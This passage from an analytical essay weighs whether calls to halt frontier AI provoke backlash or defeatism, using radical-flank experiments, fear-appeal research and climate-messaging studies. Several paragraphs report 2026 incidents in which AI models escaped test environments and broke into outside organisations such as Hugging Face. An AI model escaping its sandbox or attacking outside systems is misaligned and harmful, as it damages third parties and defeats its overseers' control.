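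Bostrom worries that companies would unite against safety researchers and that officials might join them in playing down the risk, leaving the researchers with less money and influence. One supporter of a pause replied that companies already behave this way and that campaigners are not to blame. The reply is partly fair, since a company has commercial reasons to play down a danger whoever raises it. Evidence for backlash would have to show that companies or officials became more hostile to mild measures because of demands for a halt.

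Bostrom suggests that a failed call for a pause might bring safety work more money, but that would require donors to prefer safety work to a halt. MacAskill's donor treated the two as the same thing. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, who have tested both reactions, use psychologists' terms for them. Assimilation is when people's dislike of an extreme group spreads to related moderate groups, and contrast is when the extreme group makes the moderates look better.

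### Evidence from civil rights and Just Stop Oil

Sociologists call the resulting rise or fall in support for moderates the radical flank effect, a term Herbert Haines coined in work on the US civil rights movement. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine sympathetic to protest movements, he studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. The moderate organisations' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income increased dramatically during the 1960s, as other groups became more radical. Haines concluded that white donors had not turned against the movement but had given more to its moderate organisations.

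The data are poor. According to a review in Southern Changes, 46 per cent of the outside-income figures are estimated or missing. Even perfect figures would leave the cause uncertain, since radicals may adopt drastic tactics in response to the money and attention that moderates are already attracting.

A more recent study, published in *Nature Sustainability* (Ostarek and colleagues, 2024), surveyed the same people before and after a protest. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, knew the dates in advance. It surveyed 1,741 people through the polling company YouGov just before the protest and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards.

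Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The Fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result. Social Change Lab gives those figures for support for the group's goals. Elsewhere in its account, it reports a smaller rise in support for the group itself, from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

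The survey had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit took place during the same fortnight, so the summit could have caused the overall rise. The researchers put more weight on the finding that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (*p* = 0.007). The summit is a weaker explanation for this link, although someone who began following climate news that week could have learned more about both groups.

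The results for policy were less encouraging. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies, and the relationship was slightly negative, though not significantly so. People who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more favourable to the policies and others less so, but this pattern was also too weak to be sure of. The study therefore gives some evidence that disruption helps a moderate organisation, but none that it helps pass the moderate measures MacAskill is worried about.

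### A radical demand made by peaceful means

The halt campaign makes a radical demand but uses conventional tactics. MIRI publishes books, FLI collects signatures, and PauseAI US tells its volunteers to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Neither Haines nor the motorway study can separate the effect of a radical demand from the effect of radical tactics.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied a group's demands and tactics independently. In their first experiment, 1,116 people, with equal numbers of Republicans, Independents and Democrats, read about an animal rights group. Depending on the version they read, the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or an end to all human use of animals. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with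 blood, with some members advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about one climate group and then about a second, moderate one. Depending on the version they read, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group.

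| What the first group was like | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group, but the radical demand had no significant effect. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its actions than by its stated aims, which the group can word to suit itself.

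The halt campaign most resembles a group that combines a radical demand with peaceful tactics. In the climate experiment, the moderate group scored 1.8 points higher after such a group than after a wholly moderate one, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size, puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 5.5. So a peaceful demand for a halt may do little to help moderate groups, but the experiments don't support the fear that it hurts them.

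In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger fall than radical tactics caused. But the public may not see a ban on superintelligence as radical. FLI's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with its Statement, against 5 per cent for the status quo. If people already find a ban reasonable, they have less reason to turn against the campaigners or to find moderates more appealing by comparison. Officials and donors may see the demand as more extreme than voters do, but nobody has run these experiments on either group.

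The setting also favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and nobody told them that the groups were really one movement. Simpson and colleagues expect that opponents who convince the public of this could cancel or even reverse the benefit, and a label such as "Stop AI" encourages that belief. The second experiment also showed a hint of assimilation. Radical tactics led participants to believe that other people supported the moderate group, and once the researchers controlled for this belief, the tactics' remaining effect on support for the group was negative.

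Other experiments cast doubt on even the benefit of radical tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a French experiment with 8,001 people, several times more than in Simpson's two experiments combined. Extreme protest did not help a more moderate group, and it reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax, with larger reductions as the protest became more extreme. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports differing results from two experiments, one on a British campaign about university catering and the other on an American campaign against fracking.

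Researchers agree more about the harm to the protesters themselves. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Willer, one of Simpson's co-authors, also worked on six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Joly found that people disliked obstructive climate protest but did not turn against its goals. Experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) also found damage to the activists' image but none to the wider movement.

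All of these concern tactics that MIRI, FLI and PauseAI US avoid. But the book calls for state action against rogue data centres as a last resort, and a reader who knows only that Yudkowsky has talked about bombing data centres may think the campaigners themselves are violent. The research on extreme tactics could then apply to them.

### Pressure on politicians

A halt campaign could also help milder measures without making moderates more popular. If enough voters demand a halt, a politician may offer mandatory tests to satisfy them. Simpson and colleagues note that movements can pressure governments directly in this way, but they studied only public opinion.

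PauseAI, an international campaign group largely separate from PauseAI US, makes this its main argument. The group has spent about $600,000 since 2023 and is active in more than 15 countries. It says politicians have no constituency that cares about existential risk, and that a member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed with it but could not act without public support. This story has the same weakness as MacAskill's because it is an interested party's account of one private conversation.

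PauseAI US asks for both a halt and a milder measure. At its 2026 conference, volunteers met staff from dozens of congressional offices. They asked first for a treaty to halt frontier AI and for public statements about the risk of extinction. They could also offer a compromise, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, sponsored by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. A staffer who finds the treaty absurd might still support the bill, or might oppose it as a first step towards the treaty. An attendee thought the meetings went fairly well, but admitted that staffers are hard to read because politeness is part of their job.

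The climate movement divided this work among many groups. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says AI safety could learn from this variety, with some groups changing how the public thinks and others pressing for specific reforms. Having separate organisations also makes it harder for opponents to treat everyone as one movement. PauseAI US loses some of that protection when the same volunteer asks for both the treaty and the bill.

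### Party division and tests of AI messages

Backlash would do the most harm if it made AI safety a partisan cause, as climate change is in the United States. The campaigns had not split the public along party lines by March 2026, almost three years after the pause letter and five months after FLI's Statement. In a paper published that month, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue despite its expected effects on work.

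More recent message tests suggest that support for safety rules still crosses party lines. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one argument for safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It began with current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes.

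These were focus groups, with no random assignment, and the argument that did well was for guardrails. We can't tell from them whether the same people would have liked guardrails less after hearing someone demand a halt. No one seems to have repeated Simpson's experiment with AI groups, although it would be cheap.

### The political record of 2026

If Bostrom's fear of backlash was right, companies and officials should have united to play down the risk after the book and the Statement, and milder measures should have struggled to win support. If contrast or pressure had a stronger effect than backlash, milder measures should have gained support.

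The companies have mostly moved in the second direction. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for compulsory national regulation on 9 September. Three days later, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

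The industry is not unanimous, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, but companies have not united to deny the danger. A skeptic could say that they have adopted the language of pacing to keep control of the terms and prevent something stricter. If so, the pressure worked, though it may have achieved less than it appears.

States have also gone ahead with milder laws. New York has finalized its RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The halt campaign did not prevent this, but it is unclear whether it helped, because a state can have many other reasons to regulate AI.

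The White House's response looks more like what Bostrom predicted. In September, President Trump said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes and vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. But Trump had favoured rapid AI development since the start of his term, before the book appeared, so his refusal to slow down is poor evidence that the campaign provoked him. If Republican voters follow him, his position could still divide the parties, which the campaigns did not do. Hawley's bill and Steve Bannon's signature on the Statement show that some prominent Republicans have not followed him.

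There has been more public argument so far in October, but Trump's position has not changed. On October 5, AI company witnesses and recently departed employees spoke to the New York City Council about the technology's risks, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (KSAT, 2026).

### Campaigns or incidents?

This record is hard to interpret, mainly because AI systems caused serious incidents in the same months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents. By then, executives had good reason to want a slower pace even without the halt campaign.

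In February 2026, four months after the Statement, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The campaign was under way by then, but these incidents were not yet public. After they became public, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace. This suggests that the incidents influenced Anthropic more than the campaign did. However, Anthropic is only one company, and its models had also become much more capable in between.

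The campaign and the incidents may also have had an effect only in combination. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, a study of the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, treats trigger events as a key uncertainty for AI protest. The press could have covered the Hugging Face attack as one more computer break-in if people had not already explained why an AI system might escape its controls, and few executives might have taken that explanation seriously without the attack. If neither would have had any effect on company policy alone but together they changed it, there is no meaningful way to assign the campaign a share of the change.

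The incidents also protect campaigners from the loss of credibility that Bostrom described. None was a catastrophe, but AI systems escaped their restrictions and attacked outside targets, which makes it harder to mock people who had warned about loss of control. This protection may not last, and a year without new incidents would test the campaigners' reputation. It would also make their influence easier to judge, because if companies still wanted to slow down, a recent incident could not be the reason.

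## Defeatism: concluding that nothing can be done

The incidents of 2026 made the danger easier to believe in, but a person can believe in it completely and still do nothing. MacAskill worried that the campaign would create people like this. The reasoning he feared goes roughly as follows:

- If anyone builds superintelligence, it will kill everyone.
- Only a worldwide ban lasting decades would prevent this.
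- Governments will never agree to such a ban.
- It is therefore pointless to work on the risk from AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the claims about extinction and the ban. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) writes that they think the problem of aligning superintelligence is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Kraus adds that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. FLI's Statement makes neither claim, so someone who has read only the Statement would have to learn of them elsewhere.

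The audience's forecast that governments will never agree usually comes from what it already thinks of governments. Campaigners argue against this forecast, but they sometimes give readers another reason to believe it. Kraus points out that Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online material for their book, play down the chance that public alarm will change much, because "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks".

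### Why a small chance can be worth pursuing

The conclusion that nothing can be done follows only if a ban is certain never to happen. Most people who say a ban will never happen presumably mean that it is very unlikely, and an unlikely success can be worth pursuing when the stakes are high. If 10,000 campaigners together raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, each raises it by one in a million on average. That saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* (EU is expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) similarly argues that trying hard remains hugely valuable even if humanity is probably doomed.

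This argument depends on how much campaigning changes the odds. If the chance of a halt is the same whatever campaigners do, they are wasting their time, whether that chance is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. The argument also supports anything else with a realistic chance of helping, so it doesn't favour a halt in particular. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2022 against choosing a clever scheme that can't work and defending it on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. He wrote that people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption and soon end up making plans for a world that does not exist. Campaigners therefore need some reason to think a halt is achievable as well as desirable.

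The defeatist's conclusion also fails if something other than a decades-long ban would help. MacAskill thinks many things would. Carlsmith, who is more sympathetic to restraint, thinks even limited or temporary success in slowing AI could make a significant difference. For example, a company well ahead of its competitors could slow down and use its lead to work on safety without anyone else's agreement, although the lead might not last long.

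Someone who fears superintelligence but expects no ban could campaign anyway or work on other measures. But they might stop thinking about the subject, or decide that the danger was never real. Research on frightening messages gives some idea of when people respond in each of these ways.

### Fear, efficacy and the extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why some warnings about health and environmental risks work and others fail. According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), people first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

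Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond to a warning, and perceived efficacy, their belief that they can avert the threat, determines how they respond. Someone who thinks "I could get skin cancer, but sunscreen will protect me" buys sunscreen, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the people behind the warning are manipulating them.

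In Witte's model, people reach a "critical point" when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. A more frightening message only makes people who are confident in the remedy more willing to act, because they never reach that point, whereas people who think nothing will work reach it immediately. Those in between become more willing to act as the threat grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. If the model is right, a campaigner who has already persuaded someone in this middle group of the danger could lose them by making it sound worse.

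Self-efficacy is easy to establish for a halt, since almost anyone can phone a politician. Response efficacy is harder, because people must believe both that a halt would prevent AI takeover and that their call would make a halt more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length for the first, but people tend to doubt the second. Witte says that when a message gives no information about efficacy, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs. Someone who has watched governments fail to cooperate for 20 years will assume that they will fail again. MacAskill's potential donor, who feared AI takeover and was annoyed by talk of stopping AI, fits this pattern, though someone who just thought stopping AI was a bad idea would have been annoyed too.

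Witte designed the model for dangers that people can mostly reduce themselves, and it fits political dangers less well. She says that people who live beside a nuclear reactor may control their fear by denying the risk, ignoring it or protesting angrily. But campaigners want people to protest, and when only governments can remove a danger, protest may be the most useful thing an ordinary person can do about it. This makes the model's distinction between controlling fear and controlling danger less clear.

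### Whether frightening messages backfire

The largest review of the evidence is more favourable to campaigners than Witte's model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, messages that stress a danger to persuade people to act on it. The articles covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The table shows the main results in standard deviations. A positive number means the more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour towards what it recommended.

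| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Fear appeals with a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Fear appeals without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

An effect of 0.29 is fairly small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the more frightening message would be closer to the recommendation about 58 per cent of the time. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Frightening messages helped on average even when they did not reassure people that they could act, though about half as much as messages that did. Some theorists had predicted that messages without this reassurance would do harm.

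Raising the fear from moderate to high had no clear effect. This comparison used only 21 samples, and its wide confidence interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm. So campaigners who have already described a serious danger have little reason to expect that describing it as worse will be more effective.

These results are evidence against a simple version of MacAskill's worry, in which frightening people makes them give up. They are weaker evidence about a halt, because 202 of the 248 samples concerned health, with recommendations that included vaccination, sunscreen and breast self-examination. Most people reading a leaflet about tetanus already know that vaccination works, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. Leaving out that reassurance is quite different from recommending a remedy that the audience thinks is impossible and telling them that the easier ones are inadequate.

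Some of the individual studies come closer to this situation. In one of the larger ones, with 555 people, the frightening message had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a much smaller study, the effect was −0.60 with low efficacy and 1.40 with high efficacy, but each figure came from only 22 people, so the negative result could be due to chance. Frightening messages could still discourage some audiences even though Tannenbaum and colleagues found no backfire on average.

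In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers also measured the outcome within a day of the message, whereas defeatism might take months to develop. Fear appeals had twice as much effect when they recommended something people do once (0.43) as when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). Signing FLI's Statement is in the first category, and years of lobbying are in the second.

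Researchers dispute how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and are effective only in very rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

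### Despair about the danger and despair about the remedy

People can despair about the danger, believing that catastrophe is almost certain, or about a particular remedy, believing that it will fail. Despair about one remedy does little damage if they still have hope for another. When MIRI (2024) described its turn to campaigning in its April newsletter, it was pessimistic about alignment but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

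Whether the demand for a halt makes people more defeatist depends on what they would otherwise have heard. Someone who would have heard only that AI will probably kill everyone is better off, because a halt gives them something to campaign for. Someone who would have heard about a dozen useful measures, which is the case MacAskill has in mind, may become less hopeful on learning that all of them are inadequate.

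Yudkowsky's best-known expression of despair came before the halt campaign. On 1 April 2022, he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that survival was unattainable. Despite the date, he was mostly serious. He and Soares endorsed a clarification that, as far as its author knew, only the post's title and one of its answers were jokes.

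Yudkowsky did not tell people to stop working. Since it is hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival takes it only "from 0% to 0%", he proposed that people aim for dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival, with one point for each doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, so people can make progress on this scale even when the situation looks hopeless. When an imagined questioner asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up the fight, he answered, "Don't be ridiculous." But he also said that he was trying a little less hard himself, having partly burned out when the odds looked better.

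Some readers found this discouraging. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, agreed with the strategy but called the slogan "demotivating and depressing". Its author preferred "play to your outs", a card-game phrase for working out which cards could still win a losing game and preparing for one of them to turn up. In the comments, the author said that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt a leading alignment researcher's motivation, but was unsure how much. Another reader said that Yudkowsky's post had brought them to tears. Others liked the post, and one thought it was psychologically healthy to give people credit for partial progress.

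These reactions show that hopeless talk can discourage even people committed to the work, but not how many it discouraged, because commenters on such a post are not a representative sample. The technical field still grew, and Yudkowsky later wrote the article in *Time* and the book. The 2022 post was about the failure of alignment research and did not ask for a halt, so it is poor evidence about the effects of asking for one.

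### What surveys and experiments have measured

No published survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate how halt messaging affects fatalism, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, or willingness to act. FLI's poll about its Statement measured what people want, but someone can want a prohibition and still be sure that it will never come.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines have a similar limitation. In Witte's terms, their participants rated only the threat, so the results don't show whether they thought anyone could do anything about it.

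Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained mobilisation. The warnings may have made people defeatist, or most people may never have felt threatened. Witte gives the example of radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because most thought their own homes were safe. To tell which explanation is right for AI, a pollster would have to ask people who have not acted whether they think the danger is unreal, or real but impossible to prevent.

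An experiment could test MacAskill's claim more directly. A researcher could randomly assign people to read a warning about AI takeover alone, with a demand for a halt, or with a list of more modest measures, then check several weeks later who had donated or written to a politician. If MacAskill is right, people who read the demand for a halt would believe the danger is real but do less about it than those who read about the modest measures.

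### The campaigners' replies

The campaigners reply that they offer hope as well as a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the mobilisation of the Second World War as evidence that countries can make enormous efforts when they believe their survival is at stake. They also ask journalists and ordinary citizens to press political leaders to act. Another campaigner, who founded a group to organise the public against superintelligence, takes a view close to what Witte would have advised. He thinks half the battle is getting people to understand how dire the situation is, and the other half is showing them that they still have power.

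The Second World War showed that governments can redirect whole economies, but it is a less encouraging precedent for a halt. The Allies mobilised against an enemy, whereas a halt requires rivals to restrain themselves together. The United States also entered the war only after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humanity would respond well to a shock.

Carlsmith gives better reasons for hope. Political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. The most advanced AI also depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something physical to control. He is still fairly pessimistic, even about domestic regulation, but considers more thorough success "a live possibility", which is enough to answer someone who says the chance is zero.

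Some campaigners accuse their critics of defeatism. One told MacAskill that people had to try for a pause whether or not it was realistic, and questioned whether a donor who thought it a dumb idea took the risk seriously. This is unfair to MacAskill, who has given up on one remedy but is working on many others. The same standard would make MIRI defeatist for giving up on alignment research.

The accusation of defeatism is more serious when it concerns what governments expect of each other. An adviser who tells ministers that a rival country will never stop may give them a reason not to stop either.

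### How expecting a race can cause one

Carlsmith's example of two countries shows how this could happen. The table gives the risk of extinction in each case. He does not give a risk for the case where both countries rush, so the 55 per cent is based on the assumption that each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10% | 60% |
| You rush | 50% | 55% |

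Let *p* be the probability that the rival will rush. Your risk in percentage points is 10 + 50*p* if you hold back and 50 + 5*p* if you rush. Holding back is safer whenever *p* is below about 89 per cent. A government that cared only about survival would therefore have reason to rush only if it were almost certain that its rival would.

Real governments also care about who ends up in charge, which makes restraint more fragile. Suppose a government values a surviving world led by its rival half as much as one it leads itself, and values the result of mutual restraint midway between the two. It should then hold back only if it thinks the rival's chance of rushing is below about 54 per cent. If two such governments each put that chance at 40 per cent, both hold back and the risk is 10 per cent. If their advisers persuade them that it is 70 per cent, both rush, the risk rises to 55 per cent,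 and each government sees the other's behaviour as proof that its advisers were right.

With these numbers, if each government valued a world led by its rival at less than a ninth of one it led itself, each would rush even if it were sure the other would wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two governments would need an enforceable agreement to escape it. But the incentives to wait could also be stronger than in the table. Carlsmith points out that if both countries rush, each may add its own chance of disaster. If that raised the risk to 70 per cent instead of 55, a government that cared only about survival would do better to wait even if its rival rushed.

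In the intermediate case, restraint is stable as long as both governments believe in the danger and each expects the other to hold back. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will not be restrained by reassurance about its rival's intentions, but the campaigners' warnings might convince it that the danger is real and so give it its own reason to hold back.

So the charge of defeatism has some force against people whom governments listen to, if the real situation resembles the intermediate case. It has much less force against a private donor, whose doubts are unlikely to affect what one government expects of another. Unfounded confidence is also dangerous, because a government that holds back when it wrongly trusts its rival faces a 60 per cent risk, the worst result in the table. A government therefore needs some way to check what its rival is doing.

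## What research on climate-change messaging shows

MacAskill's evidence for defeatism came from climate change. He thinks many people have already given up, and that doom-laden messages are the reason. The second claim is easier to test, because researchers can show people a frightening message and observe what they do next.

### An experiment in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the largest such test, compared 11 messages and exercises that behavioural scientists around the world had proposed. The data, collected between July 2022 and July 2023, cover 59,440 people from 63 countries who passed the attention checks. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of the 11 or to a control group, which read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

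One of the messages was meant to upset people. Participants read, alongside pictures, that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone whose fears stopped at polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". They rated how hopeful, scared or helpless they felt about climate change before and after reading the message.

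Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a post about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions. Finally, they could do a tedious task to get trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight, and participants could stop whenever they liked.

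| Outcome | Best result from any message | Result of the frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | 2.3 points higher, after making climate change feel close to home | No clear effect |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | 2.6 points higher, after writing a letter to a child of the future | No clear effect on average |
| Willingness to share the post | 12.1% higher, after the frightening message | 12.1% higher |
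| Pages completed for trees (0–8) | No message beat the control group | Fewer pages |

The estimated increase in sharing is fairly precise (between 9.8 and 14.6 per cent), but it excludes the third of participants who did not use social media. The effect on policy support varied with people's belief in climate change. Among those who scored below about 65 on the 100-point belief scale, the frightening message appeared to reduce support for climate policies. Most participants scored well above that level, and the average was nearly 86.

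The tree-planting result is closest to MacAskill's worry. Vlasceanu and colleagues write that the frightening message appeared to reduce tree planting. They do not give the size of the reduction in their main text, but their other figures give some idea of it. In the control group, 53.1 per cent of people completed all eight pages, compared with 50.7 per cent of the whole sample. If the control group was a twelfth of the sample, about 50.5 per cent of people who received one of the 11 messages did so, 2.6 percentage points fewer than in the control group. The rate for the frightening message may have been lower than this average.

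### Why people planted fewer trees

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people who had just read about a catastrophe may have thought eight trees were pointless. But three other messages also appeared to reduce tree planting: one that made climate change feel close to home, one that invited people to work together, and the letter to a child. The invitation to work together was not a message of doom, and the letter increased policy support more than anything else in the experiment.

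The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete. The survey was supposed to take about 15 minutes, and participants who had just spent several of them writing a letter may not have wanted to search through numbers. When the researchers adjusted for this time, five of the 11 messages increased tree planting, though some others still reduced it. Impatience therefore seems to explain part of the result.

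In Norwegian SciTech News' *Gloom and doom warnings about climate change do not work*, Isabel Richter, a psychologist who worked on the experiment, suggests that sharing a post can feel like taking action, after which people get on with their lives. The data give little support for this, since people in every group who were willing to share the post also planted more trees. But this may be because keen people do more of both, so Richter could still be right about some participants.

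A separate analysis looked at the emotions of the 5,167 people who read the frightening message. Their anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt rose, and people with more of these feelings tended to score higher on every climate outcome. If the message had mainly made people despair, we would expect the most upset readers to have scored lowest. The analysts also asked about helplessness, the feeling closest to defeatism, but did not list it among the emotions that rose.

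The results for political groups are also hard to explain by despair. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, split 51,224 of the participants into more liberal and more conservative halves within each country. The frightening message reduced tree planting in both halves, but among conservatives eight of the 11 messages reduced it, including a hopeful one about successful protests and the recovery of the ozone layer.

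The result may also depend on the task. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification* (2025) reports that making climate change feel closer increases people's motivation to exert effort against it, but the same kind of message had reduced tree planting in the larger experiment.

In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict how the messages would affect Americans. The academics did better on belief and policy support, but neither group could predict the effect on tree planting. Intuitions about how messages change people's behaviour therefore deserve little weight on their own, including MacAskill's about doom-laden messages and the campaigners' that plain warnings will rouse the public.

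### Disbelief and complacency

Some researchers warn that frightening messages make climate change seem insurmountable, while others think that playing down the threat makes people complacent. *Can you picture it* (Troy, 2025) calls this an active scholarly debate, and smaller experiments have produced evidence for both sides.

The best-known evidence against dire warnings comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) by Feinberg and Willer, who later worked with Simpson on the radical flank experiments. They suspected that people who believe the world is just would doubt warnings of a catastrophe that strikes the innocent, because they would find it hard to accept. In their first experiment, which Blackman (2011) describes, 97 students read one of two newspaper articles about global warming. Both articles began with the same facts from the United Nations' climate panel, but one ended with apocalyptic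 consequences and the other with possible solutions, such as new technology.

Students with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the apocalyptic article. The hopeful article reduced scepticism whatever students believed about justice. The second experiment tested whether strengthening people's belief in a just world would make them more sceptical. It had only 45 volunteers, recruited through the classified-advertising site Craigslist, according to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*. Feinberg and Willer report that both experiments supported their explanation.

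Feinberg and Willer's samples were very small. About a hundred times as many people read the frightening message in the 63-country experiment as read each article in their first study, and the message did not reduce belief in climate change on average. Feinberg and Willer may still be right about a minority, since the message reduced policy support among people who already had doubts.

Even if their result is sound, these students became less sure that there was a danger, which is disbelief rather than defeatism. MacAskill's potential donor was already convinced about AI takeover, so a theory of why people deny frightening facts does not explain that donor's reaction.

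*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether good news about carbon emissions motivates people. Global emissions had stopped growing in 2014, and some commentators thought such news would encourage people who were tired of gloom. In the study, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, and it motivated them less. It also did not make them feel more able to make a difference, though that was the main reason for expecting it to work.

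In a separate study of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions were strongly related to motivation and feelings of efficacy, while hope was only weakly related to either. This counts against the view that people who feel gloomier also feel less effective. But the pessimistic message in their experiment was about slow progress, which implies that people should try harder, not that their present efforts are useless.

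### How many people are fatalistic, and what goes with it

MacAskill is right that some people see the danger of climate change and have given up. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* (2026) sorted people aged 50 and over in England into five groups by their answers about climate risk. It classed 11.1 per cent as "risk-aware but fatalistic", about 62 per cent as engaged or highly engaged, 21.5 per cent as uncertain and 5.8 per cent as dismissive. Fatalists outnumbered the dismissive by almost two to one, but made up about 15 per cent of those who clearly recognised the risk.

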